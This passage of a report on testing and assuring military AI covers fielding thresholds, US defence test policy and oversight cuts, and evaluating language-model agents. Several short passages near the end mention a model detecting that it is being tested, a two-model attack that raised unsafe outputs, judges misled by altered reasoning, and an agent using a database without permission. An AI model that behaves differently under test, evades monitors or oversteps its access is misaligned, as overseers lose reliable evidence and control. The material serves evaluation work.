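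Supporters of numerical methods can reply that leaving out the number doesn't remove the uncertainty. One practitioner found it useful to give experts a provisional probability and ask them to correct it. Assurance 2.0 uses probabilities to weigh individual pieces of evidence but rejects a single measure of confidence for the whole case. This seems reasonable, because a failure rate from a representative sample has a clear basis, while an overall score of 0.82 often doesn't. But Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied it to the risk that people misuse an advanced model for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners must set the thresholds themselves.

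### What a disagreement can mean

Two methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same situation, with one showing a failure and the other showing none. The failure may be real and one method may have missed it. The conflict may also arise because the model behind one of the methods is wrong, or because the specification is wrong and classes harmless behaviour as a failure or harmful behaviour as acceptable.

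Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, studied disagreements between three driving simulators. Their program, MultiSim, creates roads, tests a lane-keeping system on each road in two simulators, and favours roads on which both show a failure. They called a failure valid if it also occurred in the third simulator. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for single-simulator searches.

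The best pair of simulators depended on the system under test. Two systems were best tested with BeamNG and Donkey, which differ in how they model the car's physics, and the third with BeamNG and Udacity, which differ in how they draw the scene. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each pair suits systems with a particular weakness, in control or in perception. This fits the covariance model, in which a second simulator adds most when it differs from the first in the factors that matter for the failure.

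Some disagreements between simulators probably came from an inaccurate model of the car. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other simulators, which may explain why many failures occurred only there. Other disagreements were harder to interpret because a real car might behave either way. In BeamNG, for example, one system sometimes moved into the left lane on a road segment shorter than 15 metres before a left turn, but in Donkey it stayed in its lane.

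Requiring agreement also discards real failures that only one simulator models correctly. To save time, Sorokin and colleagues tried skipping any road where a trained classifier predicted more than a 70% chance that the simulators would disagree. The search then found more valid failures on average, but they counted a failure as valid only if both simulators could reproduce it. Many of the predicted disagreements lay near the boundary between passing and failing, where a small difference in physics can change the verdict. If the limit is 1 metre from the lane's centre and the car strays 0.98 metres in one simulator and 1.02 in the other, the distances are more informative than the verdicts.

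To find out which explanation is right, a team can confirm that both methods used the same system, situation and requirement, then repeat the case in a more realistic setting. Bak and Tran did this by replaying each collision with the original networks. If the failure recurs and causes harm, engineers should repair the system and ask why the other method missed it. If it does not recur in enough trials, the model is probably wrong, and the team should also re-examine the cases where that model showed no failure.

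A wrong specification is harder to notice, because every method that uses it may agree. SMIRK's two simulated collisions did not violate its braking requirement. A specification can also be too strict, as when Reluplex found unimportant wrong answers in an ACAS Xu network. The reference answers in an experiment can also be too narrow. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scored tools that try to locate the fault in a failing network. The best average recall against a single reference answer was only 0.31. Some apparent misses may be correct, because different changes to a network can fix the same failure.

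Confirmation bias affects these decisions too. A team close to a deadline will be tempted to blame the simulator when it finds a failure and trust it when it finds none. The team can guard against this by deciding before testing what evidence would justify dismissing a failure, and by keeping each unexplained disagreement in the assurance case as a defeater.

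## From test evidence to a decision to field

Once a team has written an assurance case, someone must decide whether to field the system (put it into operational military use). If the last test found no faults, the decision depends on how likely that test was to reveal a serious one.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 20% of new vehicle detectors have a serious fault, and a test never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 detectors, 200 are faulty. A method with a detection power of 60% catches 120 of these and passes the other 80, along with the 800 sound ones. A detector that passes therefore has an 80 in 880 chance of being faulty, or 9.1%. A method with a detection power of 95% passes only 10 faulty detectors, so the chance is 10 in 810, or 1.2%.

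Whether either figure is low enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Doctors face a similar choice when they must treat a patient, or not, before the diagnosis is certain. Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold for this choice in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* derives it by comparing the expected utility of treating with that of not treating. For fielding, let p be the probability of a serious fault, B the benefit of fielding a sound system instead of holding it back, and C the cost of fielding a faulty one instead of holding it back. Fielding is better on average when

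(1 − p) × B > p × C, which means p < B / (B + C).

If C is 19 times B, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A clean result from the stronger method then supports fielding the system, while a clean result from the weaker method supports holding it back.

### Where the inputs come from

The 20% could come from the record of earlier systems, but few developers of learned systems have such a record. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a review of how the US military tests new equipment, called for test agencies to record the tests they ran, the cost of any later retrofit and the reason for it. These records would help estimate both the prior and the detection power, because they would show which faults the tests had missed.

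The prior matters less when the test is strong. With a threshold of 5%, a clean result from the 95% method supports fielding for any prior up to 51%. For the 60% method, the limit is 12%.

If the prior probability of a serious fault is 20%, a method must find at least 79% of such faults for its clean result to support fielding. A team that finds 19 of 20 planted faults would report a detection power of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 75%. At that power, a clean result would leave a 5.9% chance of a serious fault, which is too high to support fielding. It is also doubtful whether planted faults resemble natural ones. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, how a behaviour was planted changed the success rate more than the best tool did. The decision-maker should also ask who chose the test systems, since a method's developers may favour systems on which it does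 well.

An average detection power can hide poor results on the worst faults. If a method finds all of 90 mild faults but only 5 of 10 severe ones, its overall power is 95%, but its power for severe faults is 50%. If the 20% prior is for severe faults, a clean result leaves an 11% chance that one is present. Severe faults may well be harder to find in a military system, because some appear only when an opponent provokes them.

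Holding back a good system is also a mistake, and it is common when tests are small. The National Research Council considers a rule that approves a system if the test shows, with 80% confidence, a reliability of at least 81%. With 50 trials, a system needs a true reliability of 88.5% to have a 79% chance of approval. Delay does more harm when soldiers need the system urgently. If the need doubles B, the threshold rises to 9.5%, and even the weaker method's clean result is enough. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes the same effect in medicine, where withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. But anyone who wants a system soon can call the need urgent, so it is safer to agree on the size of the harms before seeing the test results.

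### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

If the prior probability of a fault is somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the detection power between 50% and 95%, the probability of a fault after a clean result is between 0.6% and 18%. A sceptic could reasonably say that such a calculation is no help in deciding whether to field the system. Even in medicine, where doctors make the same kind of decision repeatedly, there is no agreed way to set the threshold for acting.

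The National Research Council accepted that the costs rest partly on subjective judgement, since setting them means weighing a soldier's life against money for tests. It wanted those judgements stated openly and expected that precise cost figures would seldom matter. The detector example partly supports that expectation. A 1.2% chance of a fault justifies fielding unless a faulty detector does more than 80 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A 9.1% chance justifies it only if the ratio is below 10. People who cannot agree on a ratio of 19 may still agree that it is over 10 and under 80, which is enough to decide both cases. The calculation is of little use when the chance of a fault is close to the threshold, or when nobody can narrow down the detection power.

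The main alternative is to sort hazards into classes and require more work on the worse ones. The US Department of Defense does this in its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, whose current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard has four classes of severity, from catastrophic, which includes any death, to negligible. Engineers combine severity with probability for most hazards, but for software they combine it with how much control the software has to set the level of rigour. Software that could cause a death by itself, with no chance for anyone to intervene, requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the software only gives information to a person who makes the decision, engineers can leave out the analysis of design and code.

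Setting a required level of rigour for software avoids inventing a failure probability, but the activities it requires may have little power to find the faults of a learned system. For example, reading the code of a neural network does not reveal what the network learned. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses the similar approach in civil aviation, where the strictest level of software assurance has 71 objectives. It interprets extra assurance as a higher probability that the software is free of faults. Under that interpretation, a level of rigour also implies a probability, though nobody has stated its value.

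MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012 and is under review. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had identified 62 gaps, and that a new version, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved it. In May 2026, a local safety supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still referred to 882E.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a qualitative scheme specifically for military AI. A system must meet five criteria: it behaves as commanders intend, tests justify confidence in it, somebody oversees it throughout its life, its data suit the task, and its users are trained to work with it. In an urgent case, commanders may field a system that only partly meets one criterion if they know about the shortfall and take steps to limit it. The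 criteria cover matters that the probability calculation leaves out, such as operators who trust the system too much, but Browne and Bailey don't specify how much evidence is enough. They acknowledge that thorough testing delays fielding and consider the delay justified because failure in combat could do so much harm. They don't weigh this against the harm of going without the system. The scheme and the calculation can be combined by adding to the second criterion an estimate of how likely the tests were to find a serious fault.

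### When a further test is worth its cost

A further test helps only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision. After a clean result from the 60% method, the detector has a 9.1% chance of being faulty, so the army holds it back. A second method can change that decision only if it finds more than 47% of the faults that the first one missed. Otherwise, the chance stays above 5% even after another clean result.

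Whether a method reaches 47% depends on which faults the first method tends to miss. Suppose easy and hard faults are equally common, and the first method finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Most of the faults it misses are then hard. The table compares running the first method again with using a different method that finds 20% of easy faults and 70% of hard ones.

| Second test | Share of all faults it finds | Share it finds of those the first test missed | Chance of a fault after two clean results |
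|---|---|---|---|
| Same method again | 60% | 37.5% | 5.9% |
| Different method | 45% | 64% | 3.5% |

Only the different method is worth running, although it is weaker overall. Of 1,000 detectors that passed the first test, about 909 are sound, and fielding each one gains B. Another 33 have a fault that both methods miss, and fielding each of those loses 19B. The army holds back the rest, so the average gain across all 1,000 is about 0.28B per detector. The second test is worth running if the combined losses from testing and delay are less than 28% of the benefit of fielding a sound detector.

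False alarms can make a test worthless even when it detects a fair share of faults. Suppose a detector has passed the 95% method and has a 1.2% chance of being faulty. If another method finds 60% of faults but also raises an alarm on 20% of sound detectors, an alarm would increase that chance only to 3.6%. The army would field the detector with or without the alarm, unless engineers could find out whether the alarm was real. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two probabilities of disease between which a test can change a doctor's decision. For this method, the corresponding probabilities of a fault are 1.7% and 9.5%, and the range narrows once the cost of the test is included.

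Ordinary calculations of test size do not account for the decision to field the system. The National Research Council describes the plan for a trial of the Longbow Apache helicopter against the older Apache. The planners wanted to detect a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a hit, with a 10% risk of missing the improvement and a 10% risk of seeing one that was not there. This required about 325 firing opportunities for each helicopter. The two risks were equal regardless of the consequences of each mistake. The council proposed instead to continue testing only while the next test costs no more than its information is worth. Under this rule, it may be better to run 40 trials and then decide whether to run 40 more than to commit to 80 at the start.

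Testers can prepare for this by naming the decision before they build the test, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises. They should know, for example, whether the result alone will determine the decision or experts will interpret it first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) adds that if two evaluations reveal nearly the same things, only the less burdensome one is necessary. But it argues that no single metric can compare the information that evaluations provide. The figure of 0.28B, for instance, covers only the decision to field and leaves out what engineers might learn about repairing the system.

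Finding faults is useful only if the team can repair them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a company that received new findings about its AI system every two weeks but changed the version in use only three times in five months. This suggests that the company was short of repair capacity more than information, although deliberately bundling changes would have produced the same pattern. A team with a long list of unrepaired faults may gain more from hiring an engineer than from another search for faults.

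### Between fielding and holding back

The National Research Council found that the choice after operational tests is almost never just between cancelling a system and deploying it without further development. Intermediate options matter because they change the possible losses and benefits. Suppose a restriction on the detector reduces the loss from fielding a faulty one from 19B to 5B and the benefit of fielding a sound one from B to 0.6B. Holding back is then best if the chance of a fault is above 10.7%, restricted fielding is best between 2.8% and 10.7%, and full fielding is best below 2.8%. The weaker method's clean result now supports restricted fielding, and the stronger method's still supports full fielding. This assumes that the restriction limits the harm from faults that testing missed, and whether it does depends on the kind of restriction.

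**Narrower permitted use** reduces exposure to failures in conditions that the tests covered badly or not at all. If the army tested a detector thoroughly by day and barely at night, it can permit use by day only. Browne and Bailey suggest such "do not use" conditions for systems with inconsistent performance. *CUBICS* (2026) supports such decisions by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation. A restriction does not protect against failures that the tests missed within the permitted conditions. It also requires operators to recognise when they have left those conditions, and an opponent may try to force them out.

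**Staged release** limits the harm from fairly common failures that unrealistic tests missed. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that traditional engineering expects the first unit sold to be safe enough for full production. For driverless cars, they would accept more uncertainty at first if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty. If ten drones fly 100 missions each, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 missions has a 63% chance of appearing, but one that occurs once in a million has only a 0.1% chance. A small release also won't reveal a weakness that an opponent has found and is saving until the whole army depends on the system.

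**Run-time limits** contain failures that would push the system past a fixed boundary, whatever their cause, so they can help with failures that nobody imagined. A simple device that stops a vehicle may not need machine learning, which makes it easier to verify. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a limit for an unmanned aircraft that taxies using a learned system. A statistical model estimates the aircraft's true position, and the assurance claim fails if the model gives a probability of at least 30% that the aircraft is two metres or more off the centre line. The team chose 30% using its industrial partners' judgement, to avoid runway accidents without stopping too often. If 30% is the break-even point, straying that far is about 2.3 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. Limits cannot contain a wrong output that stays inside them, such as a confident misidentification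 of a vehicle, and stopping may be dangerous in combat.

Monitoring limits the recurrence of failures that leave a visible trace, but it does not prevent the first one. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses tests before deployment as the prior for how reliably a safeguard works, then updates it with observations in use. This assumes that the tests were representative. If a safeguard worked in 98 of 100 tests but only 40 of 50 uses, the combined rate of 92% is misleading, because the difference suggests that the tests did not resemble use. Monitoring also misses silent failures. When a detector overlooks a hidden vehicle, the error may go unrecorded unless somebody finds the vehicle later.

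**An expiry date on the evidence** guards against failures that arise after the test because the software, surroundings or opponent has changed. Suppose a detector starts with a 1.2% chance of a serious fault, and each month there is a 1% chance that a change introduces one. Without new evidence, the chance of a fault passes 5% after four months, so the army should test again before then. Some changes should end permission to use the detector at once, including retraining, a new sensor or a move to another region.

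## Defence rules and practice for testing AI

When developers retrain a detector, somebody has to notice and order a new test. In the United States, whether that happens depends partly on the rules for acquiring military software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme through these rules, with a conventional software programme for comparison. At each point where a programme office must write a document or make a decision, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for the needs of AI. The rules for the main software pathway covered cybersecurity and modular development consistently, but gave weak guidance or none on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance falls. Supplementary documents filled only some of these gaps.

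### American acquisition rules

The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, requires software-intensive programmes to use its Software Acquisition Pathway. Instruction 5000.87, from October 2020, divides the pathway into two phases. During planning, the programme office writes strategies for testing, acquisition, cybersecurity and product support. During execution, developers build, test and release the software in short cycles. A separate instruction, 5000.89, covers test and evaluation. An office that builds an autonomous weapon must also follow Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems.

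The AI-specific guidance is in other documents. In 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's work on AI, issued a framework for test strategies and more detailed test guidance. Lugo and Davis class both as supplementary and conclude that programme offices must rely on inconsistent local interpretation. Two offices with similar detectors could therefore set different conditions for a retest. Lugo and Davis studied documents rather than real programmes, so an experienced office may already do more than the rules require. They recommend a version of the pathway adapted to AI.

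Some weaknesses in the test rules affect all weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, made 13 recommendations for revising the department's policies. They include involving testers in acquisition strategies and testing repeatedly during development, using digital twins (detailed software copies of a system). The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Early involvement matters for learned systems because a tester who joins late may find that nobody set aside test data or recorded the conditions in which the training images were taken.

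To judge how much confidence a clean test result justifies, a commander needs to know the test's detection power, which is how likely it is to reveal a fault. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what it examines, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They sorted the practices under eight headings: functional performance, non-functional performance, robustness, behavioural stability, differential performance, security, safety and human-machine teaming. These headings all describe the system or the people using it, not the detection power of the tests. An individual document could still ask for detection power, but a team could report everything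 in the review's definition of a practice without including it.

### Britain and Germany

The UK Ministry of Defence has a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, and in October 2025 its senior officers for responsible AI published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*. Richard and colleagues take their definition of test and evaluation from a 2026 ministry publication. The purposes of test and evaluation are to understand systems, to improve them, and to assure that they are safe and fit for use, and no single method serves all three equally well.

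In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss rather than a state rule, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose ways to adapt civilian testing methods to defence. They note that states buy military hardware over decades, while AI models may need updates within hours. They argue that simulation-based testing and continuous assurance, developed for cars and factories, could help, but must first be validated under attack and in contested conditions. Their plan begins with adversarial testing in 2026–2027, continues with incremental certification and an open benchmark for robustness, and ends with trials involving real operators in 2029–2030. Fortiss has an interest in the plan because it offers itself as a partner for the work. Its caution about civilian methods is still reasonable, since a simulator built to represent traffic may represent jamming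 badly.

### Waivers and thirty-day adoption

In January 2026 the US department released an AI Acceleration Strategy. According to a commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless Congress has written them into law. The board therefore cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires for some weapons. But it could waive requirements based on the supplementary AI test guidance, because the department wrote that guidance itself.

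The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated this limit. It also made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered standard test methods and a reserve corps of outside experts. A War on the Rocks article objects that the memorandum named no office to lead assurance and directed no money to it.

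Thirty days is long enough for many automated tests. Suppose 100 copies of a model each complete one task a day for 20 days. If all 2,000 runs are representative and none fails, they rule out failure rates above about 0.15% at 95% confidence. Fewer runs are possible when people must judge the results. If each run takes one person an hour to judge, three people could judge about 480 in a month, which would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% even if none failed. A month also leaves little time for exercises with troops.

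War on the Rocks also reports that the department relies on benchmarks supplied by the companies that sell the models. The military's Maven Smart System, which helps identify and prioritise targets, shows why independent figures would be useful. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These results date from 2024 or earlier, and no newer public figures show whether the gap has closed.

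The department has also moved its chief AI office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary, under the chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that this would sideline AI. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helped the office concentrate on delivering systems. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reported that by October 2026 a Super Intelligence Office was supporting Maven and had to get such tools to troops quickly and on a large scale.

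### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent Pentagon office that oversees tests of new weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. The table gives the figures by area from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026).

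| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column's total is 37 short of 126, probably because it omits units that the office closed. Military Times (2026) reports that the reorganisation eliminated two directorates, including one for emerging technologies. When staffing partly recovered to 45 posts, the restored posts went mainly to space and cyber, and land warfare regained only one of the 15 it had lost.

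The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, rather than because of the staff cuts. The number of programmes per authorised post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. Staff told GAO that they had become responsible for more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

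Coverage is lowest for programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route that skips some acquisition steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Its staff warned that the armed services could use rapid pathways to avoid tests required by law. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

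GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm a case in which a fielded weapon had an undetected defect. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because an office that examines fewer programmes will also document fewer defects.

An invented example shows how much oversight could matter. Suppose the armed service's own test finds 60% of serious faults, and advice from the independent office would raise this to 80%. If 20% of new systems have a serious fault, the chance that a system has one despite a clean result is 9.1% without the advice and 4.8% with it. If the service fields a system only when that chance is below 5%, a clean result would be enough only with the advice. If the service's test already found 95% of serious faults, the advice would add little.

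GAO (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to an inquiry from Congress. The office had already missed a deadline for a separate report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing.

### The responsible AI division

A second GAO report, from October 2026, examined the department's programme for responsible AI. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* lists the programme's six tenets, which include governance, warfighters' trust, validating requirements, and managing AI products throughout their life. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February,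 and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

GAO also surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That figure is hard to interpret because teams that look more carefully will identify more risks.

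The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so the teams may not have decided yet. But a project without a monitoring plan may fail to collect data that later monitoring would need, such as a record of how the system behaved when it was new. GAO did not choose its ten projects at random from the department's more than 300, and even if it had, the true share with this uncertainty could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

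GAO recommended that the department address the staffing needs and define the council's duties and meetings more clearly. The department agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### The arguments for speed and for oversight

Hegseth argues that delay also endangers troops. Announcing wider acquisition reforms in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In January 2026 he argued that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He expected the cuts to the test office to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He described the functions he was removing as redundant obstacles to rapid deployment.

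Critics reply that the armed services and their contractors need an outside check. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the people who built a weapon may not tell you whether you tested it properly. The services have their own test organisations, but the independent test office oversees their plans and reports shortfalls to Congress. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) adds that the test office lost senior civilian posts that had put its staff on more equal terms with military programme leaders. Without those posts, testers may find it harder to get a test plan changed.

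Urgency raises the decision threshold, but Hegseth's distinction between acquisition risk and operational risk applies best to money and schedules. If a programme wastes $100 million on a weapon that never enters service, the loss stays within acquisition, but an undetected fault becomes an operational risk as soon as troops use the weapon.

Both sides could test their claims against past programmes. If the office seldom found anything that the services' own tests had missed, its oversight was largely redundant, unless the services had tested better because they expected its review. If it often found serious faults, the $300 million saving may be poor value. GAO suggests that the department may need its own store of digital test data, instead of relying on one that a contractor manages. Such a store would make the comparison easier if it also recorded who found each fault, when, and how.

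### Language-model agents in command

In June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, a system in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational data and present commanders with options. An agent here is a language model with memory, access to tools such as databases and sensors, and a program that lets it carry out a task in many steps. The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation. Richard and colleagues ask whether existing methods can support this. They extracted eight assumptions about the system under test from their 240 practices, and they argue that agents weaken all of them.

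| Assumption | Why it may fail for an agent |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide relevant behaviour into classes | The agent combines tools into actions nobody listed |
| Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are known before deployment | New tools and agents can join after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early variations affect later steps, and memory can carry over between runs |
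| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Memory changes behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of components are a good guide to the whole | Each agent acts on text that another has just written |
| An operator can supervise the system | It may produce more decisions than a person can examine |

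Partition testing relies on the first assumption. In one of the review's examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, separately, moving the unit that screens the main attack one hour before the attack begins. A tester who puts both proposals in a class called "unit reassignments" and samples one may see only the harmless move. Classes in ordinary software can also mix harmless and harmful cases, but with an agent it is harder to know before the test which distinctions matter.

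A rule that requires a retest after each software change will not cover changes in an agent's memory. Suppose an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch to the next. If it stores its own guesses alongside sensor observations, the next officer may be unable to tell them apart. The agent's behaviour will also gradually come to depend on those guesses, even though its software version stays the same.

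The argument about repeated trials is weaker when a tester can reset the agent between runs. Errors build up within a run. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. But a tester can treat the whole run as one trial and restore the same memory and surroundings before the next. The runs can then be independent, and the usual calculations apply to an agent that starts in that state. They do not apply to the same agent after a month of accumulated memory, and resetting the memory does not help if the model detects that it is being tested.

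Combining agents can also create failures that no component shows alone. In a 2024 experiment that the review cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. A military planning system could fail without an attacker if separate agents planned supplies, a strike and intelligence collection from different assumptions about where the forces are, even if each plan were sound on its own.

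Testing the whole team is therefore necessary, but chance can hide the effect of a change. A 2026 study of ten recent ways of coordinating agents found that seven had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. A tester needs about 900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level. In a demonstration with 20 runs, the worse version could easily score higher.

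These objections come mainly from reasoning about how agents work. Richard and colleagues did no experiments, and they note that most of the relevant literature predates the deployment of agents. They relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews with experts they found through personal contacts, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

### Claims that testers may still be able to support

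Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims: three about specifying its behaviour, three about its stability, and four about teams of agents. Several of these depend on methods that are still immature.

Testers can judge an agent acceptable for a limited role under stated conditions. Developers of driverless cars already define the roads, weather and speeds for which they design a car, then test within those limits. A military team could do the same for an agent that only tracks supplies in one region. The limits must include whatever could change the result, as the sensor's angle may have done for the Air Force's targeting program. They are harder to set in war than on roads, because an opponent can change the conditions deliberately.

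Another claim is that testers can recognise an unsafe course of action even when the final answer looks right. For example, an agent might recommend the correct target after consulting a database it had no permission to use. To catch this, the test oracle must examine the agent's steps as well as its answer. A second language model can do this quickly, but rewording its instructions can change its verdict. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false-positive rate of such judges by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to exploration than to certification.

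A separate program can block some failures while the agent is running by checking each proposed action against explicit rules and stopping any that break them. In one design, engineers formally verify the policy before deployment, so that only a quick comparison remains during use. This works for a rule such as "do not give orders to units outside this list", but not for a goal such as "support the main attack", which nobody can state precisely enough to check every action against it.

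Testers can also measure how much an agent's results vary between runs with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. They should report the results for each scenario, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. An agent that always succeeds in nine scenarios and always fails in the tenth has the same average success rate as one that succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario. An operator could avoid the first agent's failures by not using it in the tenth scenario, but the second agent could fail in any of them.

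Once an agent is in use, its operators can keep a frozen copy of the version that passed the tests and give it a sample of the inputs that the working agent receives. If the two agents' answers differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the working agent's accumulated memory may be the cause. Testers can check this by changing items in the memory while keeping everything else the same. Comparing an agent with its past behaviour won't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

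For teams of agents, Richard and colleagues suggest in their review planting known errors in the messages that agents send each other and recording how far each error spreads. Testers can take the errors from a published list of 14 failure types or from earlier runs. The review proposes this mainly to trace the causes of failures, but the share of planted errors that a team's checks catch would also measure the checks' detection power, though the usual doubts about planted failures apply.

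The largest remaining gap is in testing human supervision. Richard and colleagues left it out of their assessment of methods because testing it requires experiments with operators. They recommend recording how often operators reject an agent's recommendations and why. A high approval rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that operators have stopped checking them. A team could tell which by planting some bad recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the operators reject.

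The review also leaves open how much an agent's behaviour must change before someone should test it again, restore an earlier version or withdraw it. Where testers cannot produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues want someone made responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and conditions stated for when permission to use the system expires.
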